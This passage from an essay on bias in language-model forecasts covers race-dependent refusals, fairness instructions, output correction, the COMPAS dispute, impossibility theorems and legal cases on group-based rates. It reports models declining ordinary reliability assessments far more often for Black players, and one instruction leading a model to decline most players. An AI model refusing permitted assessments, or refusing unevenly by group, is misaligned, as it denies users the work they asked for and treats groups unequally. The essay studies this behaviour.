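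| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The gap was widest for GPT-5.6 Luna at high effort. Counting each declined case as 0.5, it assigned an average reliability of 0.69 to Black players and 0.78 to white players. Such averages can hide differences in how often the model declines. It declined to assess a Black male professor 27% of the time and a white male professor 10% of the time, but both averaged 0.77 because it rated the Black professor as more reliable when it did assess him.

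The result does not hold for every model. Terra declined to answer more often for white players, and Opus never declined. With Claude Fable 5.1, a safety filter blocked the prompt before the model could answer for 66% of Black players and 41% of white players.

An answer of 50% is defensible on its own, because the model knew nothing about the player's record and the player sounded unsure of how much the report was worth. The prompt also defined 50% as "no information". When the researchers removed that definition, Luna declined less often, but still declined for 27% of Black players and 3% of white players. The report and its wording were the same for both groups, so uncertainty about the player cannot justify the difference.

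The models' explanations suggest that particular words trigger the caution. When Luna declined to assess a Black player in English, 65% of its explanations mentioned the player's identity. In Spanish, none did when the player was described as *negro*, but 70% did when the player was described as *afrodescendiente*. Luna declined to assess Indigenous players even more often than Black players, but only 3% of its English explanations for doing so mentioned identity.

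### Warnings and scores

Two simple instructions made the problem worse. In the first, Arnold and colleagues warned Luna, at low effort, that the player's reports were not always accurate. When Luna assessed players, its trust fell only from 0.83 to 0.77, but it declined 72% of Black players and 37% of white players, which widened the gap from 21 percentage points to 35. The second instruction told Luna to treat the description as irrelevant and assess everyone the same way. Luna then declined 63% to 93% of players in each group, including players with no description.

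Scoring the model against the truth worked much better. In a longer version of the game, the same player made a report in each of twelve rounds, and the model was scored on how well the reliability it stated matched whether the report was true. In one condition, it also learned the truth after each round. Luna at first declined nearly everyone, but its average estimate then rose from 0.51 to 0.76, with no clear difference between Black and white players in any round. By the last four rounds, the gap between Black and white players was below 0.02 in at least four of the five models tested in this condition.

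Luna's estimates followed Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The rule gives 1/2 with no reports and about 0.75 after 11 reports with the usual 80% true. The player's record thus replaced whatever the model had assumed from the description. Opus started higher, at 0.90 for Black players and 0.82 for white players, and lowered both estimates to the same level as Luna's as false reports accumulated.

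A score alone did not make most models decline fewer players. When Luna knew it would receive a score but never learned the truth, it declined 97–100% of players in the first round and stayed at 50% throughout. Haiku improved under those rules, declining 10–27% of players instead of 50–90%, but most other models declined more often or did not change.

Feedback on forecasts of life outcomes is harder to provide. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Each person also has only one outcome, so a model would have to learn from other people's records, and someone would have to decide which people count as similar.

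### Better facts

Another remedy is to describe the person more precisely. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2, to act as school counsellors. The models answered questions about 900 descriptions of students on a scale from 1 to 4. Some answers were forecasts, such as how likely the student was to succeed, and others were recommendations, such as which college to aim for. Each description appeared once with "a student" and once with each of 14 labels, such as "low-income" or "Hispanic male".

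When students were described vaguely, adding a label moved the average rating up or down by 0.19 points. With concrete figures, such as a grade average of 2.8 and 88% attendance, it moved the rating by 0.07. Class labels had the largest effect. With no other facts about a student, the models rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points below those of an unlabelled student, and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points above. Across all the questions, the average effect of class labels fell from 0.31 points with no other facts to 0.08 with average grades and attendance.

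Even a good forecaster would show some of this decline, because family income is useful evidence about a student's prospects when nothing else is known and less useful once the grades are known. The study had no true outcomes to compare with the ratings, so it can't separate a stereotype from a reasonable inference in the vague cases. The measure also ignores the direction of each difference, so random variation adds to it. If concrete figures made the answers steadier, the average would fall even if the models treated the groups no differently.

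Adding facts did not remove the gap in every model. DeepSeek Reasoner still rated labelled students 0.29 points higher than unlabelled ones when the description gave average grades and attendance. Adding facts could also reverse a gap. When the description was vague but positive, the models attributed immigrant students' difficulties to lack of effort 0.25 points more than they did for unlabelled students. When it gave average grades and attendance, they did so 0.30 points less than for unlabelled students.

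Adamczyk and colleagues recommend that schools collect detailed information before they consult a model. This is sensible if the details are relevant, but extra detail can also introduce new errors. Wu and Xiao found that models gave weight to numbers with no predictive value when the numbers looked like measurements.

### Instructions and unstable answers

Fairness instructions have had mixed results. They pushed GPT-5.6 Luna towards equal treatment whether or not equal treatment was right, and telling GPT-4 to avoid bias made it invent too many female and Black patients. Prompts warning models about exaggerating party differences helped some models but not others. Part of the difficulty is that a model's answers can differ between groups for no stable reason, and an instruction may change that variation without changing any bias.

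*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models for advice on pay and prices in India's technology sector, such as what salary a new graduate should expect. Each prompt included one of 87 labels for caste, religion, region, sex, disability or type of settlement. The researchers compared the answers to two prompts that differed only in the label, and measured the gap as a share of the two answers' average, so estimates of 900,000 and 1,100,000 rupees differ by 20%. The average gap was 20.2%, and ranged by model from 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9% for Sarvam 105B, which was developed in India.

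A model could have a large average gap without consistently favouring the same groups. DeepSeek V3.2 had an average gap of 32.7%, but its rankings of the groups were almost unrelated between different wordings of the same English question. Claude Opus 4.7 had a smaller gap, 12.0%, but ranked the groups much more consistently. An instruction that made DeepSeek's answers less variable could therefore halve its gap without removing any preference for a group. An instruction could also change which groups Opus favoured while leaving its average gap unchanged. Tests of an instruction should report the signed difference for each group as well as the average gap.

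Some differences were stable. Several models gave lower salary figures to people with an intellectual disability than to people with no disability. This gap could reflect real differences in pay, but Nair and colleagues did not compare the answers with actual salaries for each group. An accurate forecast could also be poor advice, because members of an underpaid group who are told what the group earns may ask for too little.

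### Adjusting the output afterwards

Users of a closed model can't retrain it, but they can correct its answers. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, describe a way to do this using only the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. In one task, they gave GPT-4o and three open models census records and asked whether each person earned more than $50,000. They also asked the models to guess each person's race, which the prompt left out. They then fitted the probabilities of these answers to the true incomes and races of people in a training set. Finally, they trained a small second model to make accurate predictions while keeping a chosen quantity similar across groups, such as the share of people predicted to have high incomes.

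The method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and equality than the uncorrected predictions in most of the tests, which also covered reoffending. In tests with the two Llama models on another set of income records, it beat a conventional model trained directly on the records when there were fewer than 1,000 examples, but did worse with more.

Guessing each person's race or sex usually improved the results, so a system may need information about groups to treat them equally. The guesses did not improve predictions of reoffending, probably because the models could barely infer race from those records. Even after fitting, they scored 66% at identifying race, on a measure where chance is 50%.

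This adjustment equalises predictions or errors between groups, which can conflict with forecasting each person's risk correctly. Correcting a departure from a known rate is simpler. The imaginary label-driven model from the swapped-rate test raised older workers' log-odds by 0.38, whatever rate the prompt stated. Subtracting 0.38 from the log-odds returns its 16.7% forecast to 12% and its 11.3% forecast to 8%. Xian and colleagues fit a model's probabilities to true outcomes before equalising anything, and that step could remove this kind of error. It requires outcomes for people like those the model will be used on, and a new version of the model may need a new correction.

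### Remedies when the prompt gives a rate

None of these studies tested a remedy in a prompt that stated how common a life outcome is in a social group. The urn game comes closest, because its prompt included the probability that each urn had been chosen and an instruction to use Bayes' rule. In nine of the ten combinations of model and effort, the models combined that probability with the colour of the first chip almost perfectly. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which was typically off by 0.17 in log-odds. Recent models can therefore use a stated starting probability accurately, at least for urns. The models in Wu and Xiao's experiment also followed a scoring rule when the prompt stated it in full.

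A fairness instruction could conflict with a stated group rate. If a prompt gives a 12% risk of job loss for workers over 55 but also says to ignore age, the model might reasonably discard the 12%. A clearer instruction would be to use the stated rate and make no further adjustment for age.

The swapped-rate test could compare the two instructions. A successful remedy would remove the difference between the group terms and keep the slope at 1, so that forecasts still followed the stated rates. An instruction that made the model answer 50% for everyone would also remove that difference, but the slope would fall to zero.

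## Can a forecast be both calibrated and fair?

Calibrated forecasts can still produce different mistakes in different groups. This became a public controversy in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), treated any score above 4 out of 10 as a forecast that the defendant would reoffend, and compared these forecasts with two years of arrest records. The table gives the results, with base rates that Chouldechova (2017) calculated from the same data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

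| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Reoffended, among those with a high score | 63% | 59% |
| Had a high score, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Had a low score, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed it, replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel reanalysed the data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race, according to CJI, the criminal justice institute where Bechtel worked. Some critics thought a cut-off score of 4 was too low, but Chouldechova found that a large gap in error rates remained with a cut-off of 7.

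Northpointe and ProPublica divided the same mistakes by different totals. Northpointe calculated what share of defendants with high scores reoffended, which is what a judge reading a score needs to know. ProPublica calculated what share of defendants who did not reoffend had high scores. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica argued that the tool looks very different from the defendants' point of view, especially to those it wrongly marked as future criminals.

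### Why the conditions conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict extends beyond COMPAS. They considered calibration within groups and two balance conditions. Balance for the negative class requires that people without the outcome have the same average forecast in both groups, and balance for the positive class requires the same for people with the outcome. These two conditions extend error-rate balance from yes-or-no decisions to probability forecasts.

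They assume that the forecaster knows, for every combination of facts about a person, the true share of such people who have the outcome. The facts can include group membership, and the forecaster may sort people into risk categories in any way, even partly at random. A real forecaster knows less, so it faces at least the same limits.

A short calculation shows where the conflict comes from. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average forecast among members without the outcome, and y the average among members with it. If the forecasts are calibrated, their average across the group equals the base rate:

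(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

This rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). So x must equal 1 − y in a group with a base rate of 50%, and three-sevenths of 1 − y in a group with a base rate of 30%. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, and the only values that fit both equations are x = 0 and y = 1. The forecaster would have to give 0% to everyone without the outcome and 100% to everyone with it.

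All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate satisfies all three, though it isn't very informative. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a workshop report by computer scientists and economists, points out that these limits apply to judges and loan officers as much as to software.

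When two groups have nearly equal base rates, the conflict between calibration and fairness can be slight. If 12% of one group and 8% of another lose their jobs, and a forecaster gives each person their group's rate, the average forecasts for people who keep their jobs differ by only four points between the groups. But if a decision depends on whether the forecast is above 10%, everyone in the first group gets one decision and everyone in the second gets the other.

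### From forecasts to decisions

Chouldechova's result concerns decisions with a cut-off. It uses four quantities for each group:

- p is the base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome who receive a flag.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome who receive no flag.

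In a group of N people, p × N have the outcome, and the tool correctly flags p × N × (1 − FNR) of them. It wrongly flags (1 − p) × N × FPR people. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for FPR gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false-negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. For example, a tool might have a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30% in two groups of 1,000 people whose base rates are 50% and 30%. In the first group, 500 people have the outcome and the tool flags 350 of them. Those 350 are 70% of everyone it flags, so it also wrongly flags 150 people, or 30% of the 500 without the outcome. In the second group, it correctly flags 210 of the 300 people with the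 outcome and wrongly flags 90 of the 700 without it, or 12.9%.

The tool could have a false-positive rate of 12.9% in both groups and keep PPV at 70%, but it would have to miss 70% of the people in the first group who have the outcome, instead of 30%. The identity means that the groups can't be equal on all three measures, but it doesn't determine which measure must differ.

Putting the COMPAS figures into the identity gives false-positive rates of 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, which match the reported rates apart from rounding. If PPV had been 61% and FNR 37% for both races, the false-positive rates would still have been about 42% and 26%. The difference in base rates can therefore account for most, but not all, of the gap ProPublica found.

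The gap can cause harm even though it has a mathematical explanation. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives defendants with high scores longer sentences. If a high score adds 12 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend serve an average of 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or 2.6 months, more than white defendants who would not reoffend. A high score can also lead to help, as with a tool that federal courts use to plan supervision after conviction. In that case, a false positive means that someone receives support they did not need, and the group with more false negatives has the stronger complaint.

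Some philosophers doubt that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who each hold a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the labels as its forecasts. If chance puts more of the heads-prone coins in one room than in another, the algorithm will have different false-positive rates in the two rooms, but using accurate labels does not seem to wrong anyone. Of the criteria Hedden examines, calibration within groups is the only one this algorithm does not violate. Unlike the difference between the rooms, however, a difference in arrest rates between real groups may come partly from earlier injustice. The example suggests that unequal error rates do not prove a forecast unfair, but it does not settle whether a court should act on the forecast.

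### What calibration misses

Forecasts that are calibrated within groups can still lead to serious discrimination. Suppose that half the loan applicants in one group have a 4% risk of default and half have a 20% risk, for a group rate of 12%. In another group, half have a 4% risk and half have a 12% risk, for a group rate of 8%. A lender uses the group's default rate as the forecast for each applicant and refuses anyone whose forecast is above 10%. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated within groups, but the lender refuses people with a 4% risk in the first group and accepts people with a 12% risk in the second.

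*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) compares this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A bank that wants to avoid Black customers could forecast default from postcodes alone. If Black and white residents of the same postcode default equally often, a given score means the same risk of default for both races. The bank could still use the scores to reject nearly all Black applicants if most live in postcodes with high default rates. It would lose some good customers by ignoring income and credit history, but a calibration check would not reveal the discrimination. A developer could cause the same harm by carelessly leaving out an important fact.

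A forecaster can also equalise false-positive rates by throwing away information. Corbett-Davies and Goel demonstrated this with forecasts of violent crime among the Broward County defendants. They merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger groups and gave everyone in a group its average risk. The original forecasts scored 76% on a measure of how well they ranked Black defendants by risk, where chance is 50%. The false-positive rate for Black defendants fell to the level for white defendants only when that score had dropped to 57%. This policy would detain Black defendants who happened to be put in a higher-risk group, rather than the most dangerous ones.

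A test also has to check whether, within each group, people who go on to have the outcome receive higher forecasts than people who do not. Otherwise, it will not detect a language model that only repeats the group rate from its prompt.

### Exaggeration as a double standard

The impossibility results do not justify exaggerating a group difference. For groups with true job-loss rates of 12% and 8%, the kernel-of-truth formula with θ = 1 gives exaggerated forecasts of 17.6% and 5.3%. Replacing these with the true rates restores calibration within groups and makes the forecasts more accurate for both.

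Correcting the forecasts always improves accuracy here, but whether it also reduces the gap in error rates depends on the cut-off. If an employer puts everyone with a forecast above 15% on a watch list, the exaggerated forecasts put the whole 12% group on it and nobody from the 8% group, while the corrected forecasts put nobody on it. With a cut-off of 10%, the correction changes no decisions, because the 12% group's forecast is above the cut-off both before correction (17.6%) and after it (12%).

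A departure that shifts everyone in a group has the same effect as giving that group its own cut-off. The imaginary label-driven model from the swapped-rate test raised older workers' log-odds by 0.38 and lowered younger workers' by 0.12. If the employer uses a 15% cut-off for everyone, older workers go on the list when their supported risk is above 10.8%, and younger workers only when theirs is above 16.6%. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue for applying one cut-off to the best available estimate of each person's risk. Removing the departure makes the 15% cut-off the same standard for both groups.

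A real trade-off appears when a departure from the base rates shrinks a true gap between groups. A model that forecasts 10% for everyone treats two groups alike at every cut-off, so it satisfies error-rate balance and both of Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions, but it fails calibration within groups. Forecasting the groups' true rates of 12% and 8% satisfies calibration but fails the other conditions. No forecast based on the same information can satisfy them all.

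### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

More information can ease the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) proved in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that calibrated forecasts can sometimes lead to decisions with equal error rates. The result doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, because it requires calibration only of the forecast and equal error rates only of the decision.

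Suppose a tool flags 70% of the people with the outcome and 20% of those without it in each of the earlier groups, which have base rates of 50% and 30%. In the first group of 1,000 people, it flags 450, of whom 350 (77.8%) have the outcome. Of the 550 it does not flag, 150 (27.3%) have the outcome. In the second group, the corresponding shares are 60% and 13.8%. If the tool gives each person the share that matches their group and whether they were flagged, its forecasts are calibrated within each group. With a cut-off of 50% for everyone, both groups also have a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 30%.

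In general, for a forecast to be both calibrated and fair, there must be a way to flag people with equal error rates in both groups. With that same flagging, the outcome must be at least as common as the cut-off among flagged members of each group and less common than the cut-off among unflagged members. Whether this is possible depends on the base rates, the cut-off and how informative the facts are. In the workforce with rates of 12% and 8% and a cut-off of 10%, the tool has to do slightly better in both groups than flagging 51% of the workers who lose their jobs and 40% of those who keep them. This is a modest standard, but a forecaster who knows only the group rates can't meet it, because they can't tell members of the same group apart.

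The groups are still unequal in other ways. Flagged people have a 77.8% risk in the first group and a 60% risk in the second, so the tool lacks the equal predictive value that Northpointe claimed for COMPAS. Among people without the outcome, the average forecast is 37.4% in the first group and 23.1% in the second, as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem leads one to expect. The solution also depends on the cut-off, and raising it from 50% to 65% would leave nobody flagged in the second group. The method may also assign scores partly at random, so that two people with identical records receive different scores, which many people would find unfair.

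Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to the COMPAS scores and removed the racial gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. They also tested it on a US household survey, using the ability to pay rent, mortgage and utility bills as a proxy for creditworthiness. A lender using the most accurate forecasts would have approved 79.5% of creditworthy people with higher education and 66.1% of those without it. Using the adjusted forecasts, the lender would have approved 72.7% of each group, and its losses would have increased by about 3%. The common practice of leaving out sensitive facts would have been worse for both groups and the lender. Approval rates would have been 60.3% for creditworthy people with higher education and 51.8% for those without it, and losses would have increased by about 14%.

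### What it costs to hide the group

Leaving group membership out of a forecast can hurt the people this is meant to protect. COMPAS scores ignore sex, although women reoffend less often than men with similar records. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who trusted the scores would detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk.

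Hiding a group label rarely hides the group, because other facts reveal it. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested a more thorough method, which alters a prediction model's internal representation of each person until other programs can barely predict the group from it. If this succeeds completely, the model flags the same share of each group, which forces errors when the base rates differ. A group's error rate is at least the gap between its base rate and the share flagged, so with base rates of 50% and 30%, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

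Parikh and colleagues tried this on seven prediction tasks, after widening the gap in base rates by removing half the positive cases from the group with fewer of them. Calibration became more unequal between groups in all seven. The gap in error rates grew in four tasks, including a Dutch dataset where it rose from 0.05 to 0.31. It shrank in the other three, which were COMPAS, where it fell from 0.15 to 0.11, and two tasks that involved chest X-rays.

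A less restrictive method makes the groups look alike only among people with the same outcome. On COMPAS, it cut the gap in error rates to 0.04 and barely affected the ranking of defendants, but calibration still differed more between groups than it did in the unaltered model.

Using different cut-offs to equalise errors also has a drawback. Corbett-Davies and Goel considered a court that detains anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent crime. To equalise false-positive rates in Broward County with the least harm, it would need cut-offs of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The 2018 text swaps these figures, but its conclusions make sense only this way round.) The court would jail some white defendants it considers safe enough to release. It would also release some Black defendants it considers dangerous, often into the communities where their victims would live.

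In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that the loss of accuracy from making predictions fairer is largely an illusion, because accuracy is measured against rearrests, and arrests are racially biased. They used the COMPAS data to build a model that classed Black defendants and others as high-risk at nearly the same rate. Compared with the most accurate model, its measured accuracy was 31% lower for Black defendants and 4.5% lower for others.

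The breakdown of mistakes makes that hard to accept in full. The article defines a "positive" as a high-risk rating, but its discussion fits its numbers only if a positive is a low-risk rating. On that reading, wrong high-risk ratings fell from 63 to 2 among Black defendants and from 27 to 1 among others, while low-risk ratings for people with a new arrest rose from 107 to 250 among Black defendants and from 124 to 171 among others. The model seems to have achieved equality by rating hardly anyone high-risk. Even if police overlook many offences by white people, the offences they record among Black people may still do harm. The extra missed rearrests would be harmless only if the arrests were unfounded or were for conduct the court has no need to prevent.

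Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite research showing that a developer can usually find several equally accurate models, some less discriminatory than others. This is a stronger argument in many practical cases, because choosing a less discriminatory one does not reduce accuracy. The argument does not apply to the model they built from the COMPAS data, which was much less accurate.

### When the base rate measures the wrong thing

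The dispute about rearrest affects any prompt that states a base rate. Suppose that 30% of people in each of two groups commit an offence within two years, but police arrest 80% of the offenders in one group and 50% in the other. The records will show arrest rates of 24% and 15%. Forecasts that match those rates would understate offending in both groups, yet an audit that used the same records would find them perfectly calibrated. A model that moved the two forecasts closer together would seem to depart from the evidence, but it would represent the difference in offending between the groups more accurately.

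How far this applies to real arrest figures depends on the crime. The bias is large for drug offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey data in which Black Americans are 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of people arrested for drug offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree about drugs but cite research in which the racial mix of people arrested for violent crimes matches the mix of offenders that victims report. In Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence.

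Cofone and Khern-am-nuai respond that Black Americans do not commit more violent crime once researchers account for poverty, neighbourhood and policing. A difference that poverty explains is still a difference in base rates, because a base rate describes a group as it is, including its poverty. But it would be a mistake to apply that difference to a person whose income and neighbourhood are already in the prompt.

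Biased records can also distort the individuating information. If police arrest Black drug sellers more often than white ones, a Black defendant with three past arrests may have sold drugs no more often than a white defendant with one. A forecaster who ignores race will rate the Black defendant as the greater risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a statistical model can learn to give those arrests less weight if its inputs include the defendant's race, provided the outcome it is trained to predict is recorded accurately. If that outcome is also a drug arrest, the model will learn the bias instead.

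Base rates are sometimes miscalculated. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year limit only to defendants who did not reoffend. The mistake put too many reoffenders in the data and raised the two-year rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It had little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates but changed the predictive values. For a tool that flags 63% of the people who reoffend and 32% of those who do not, the share of flagged people who reoffend is about 62% at the higher base rate and 53% at the lower one. Researchers had used this dataset for years, so even a well-known figure needs checking before a prompt presents it as correct and current.

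A similar problem arises in medicine when spending is used to measure illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a tool that selected US patients for extra care by predicting what they would cost. It predicted cost about equally accurately for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing that disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

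The remedy was to predict illness instead of cost. Matching the recorded costs more closely would not have fixed the error, which did not come from a stereotype about health. A language model that receives the average spending of two groups and then judges which patient is sicker could also mistake spending for a measure of illness, even if it followed every figure in the prompt.

### Using an accurate rate against one person

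Even an accurate rate for the right outcome may be an unfair basis for a decision. CCC's workshop report lists failure to treat people as individuals as a complaint separate from discrimination against groups. It also describes a principle of equity that people should not be worse off because of circumstances beyond their control, such as race or sex. Under that principle, the accuracy of a group rate does not justify leaving every member of the group worse off.

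The US Supreme Court considered such a rate in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department required female employees to pay about 15% more into the pension fund than male employees, because women live longer on average and so collect more. Nobody disputed the statistics, but the Court held that the practice violated the federal ban on sex discrimination in employment. The law protects individuals, and many women do not live as long as the average man, so they took home less pay to fund extra years of pension they would never collect.

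The department argued that equal contributions would force men to subsidise women. The Court answered that insurance always works this way, with the healthy paying for the sick and single employees paying for the families of married ones. It added that part of the difference in lifespan might come from smoking, which was more common among men. Chief Justice Burger, in dissent, thought an employer had no excuse for using averages to judge whether a particular woman is strong enough for a job, because it can test her. But it can only forecast how long she will live, and he thought it could use reliable group figures for that.

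The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result in the *Test-Achats* case (2011), but on narrower grounds. An EU directive required insurers to stop charging men and women different premiums, but let member states keep an exemption where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. A Belgian consumer organisation challenged the exemption. The Court held that a permanent exemption contradicted the directive's goal of equal treatment, and declared it invalid from 21 December 2012. It did not find that the insurers' figures were wrong. Its adviser, Advocate General Kokott, had gone further, arguing that sex was mostly a convenient substitute for habits and circumstances that insurers found harder to measure.

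The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a different view in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a man objected to the use at sentencing of a risk tool that considered sex. The court accepted this because it made the scores more accurate, which it thought served defendants as well as the justice system. It decided only whether the procedure was fair to Loomis, not whether it denied him equal protection of the law. Considering sex lowers the scores of women whose risk a sex-neutral tool would overestimate, but it puts men at a corresponding disadvantage. All three cases concern what an institution may do with a forecast, and none prevents an actuary from estimating that women live longer.

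Philosophers disagree about whether a forecast can wrong someone before anyone acts on it. Their standard example is the Black historian John Hope Franklin, who hosted a dinner at his Washington club in 1995. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to bring her coat. Suppose most of the Black men in the building that evening worked there. Tamar Gendler (2011), in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias*, argues that in such cases people in a racially divided society must either ignore base rates for which they have good evidence or spend effort suppressing the associations that come with knowing them.

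Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder (2019), in *Doxastic Wronging*, hold that a belief can wrong a person even if it never affects how anyone treats that person. They see no conflict here between morality and good reasoning, because they think a belief that could wrong someone needs more evidence than other beliefs do. Georgi Gardiner (2018), in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, thinks ordinary standards of evidence are enough, since prejudiced beliefs usually fail them. Franklin's case supports her to some extent. He told the woman that the club's attendants all wore uniforms, and he was not wearing one, so she had relied on a group rate when she could see better evidence.

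Unlike the woman's belief, a calibrated forecast leaves the question open. Putting a worker's risk of job loss at 12% does not assume that she will lose her job. But Sarah Moss, in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), argues that judgments of probability can go wrong in a similar way. Morality may require a person who relies on a statistic to keep in mind that the individual could be an exception to it. For a worker whose 12% forecast comes only from her age, that would mean looking for other facts about her before using the number. Burger's distinction applies here too, because an employer can find out how well a worker does her job, whereas nobody can look up when a pensioner will die.
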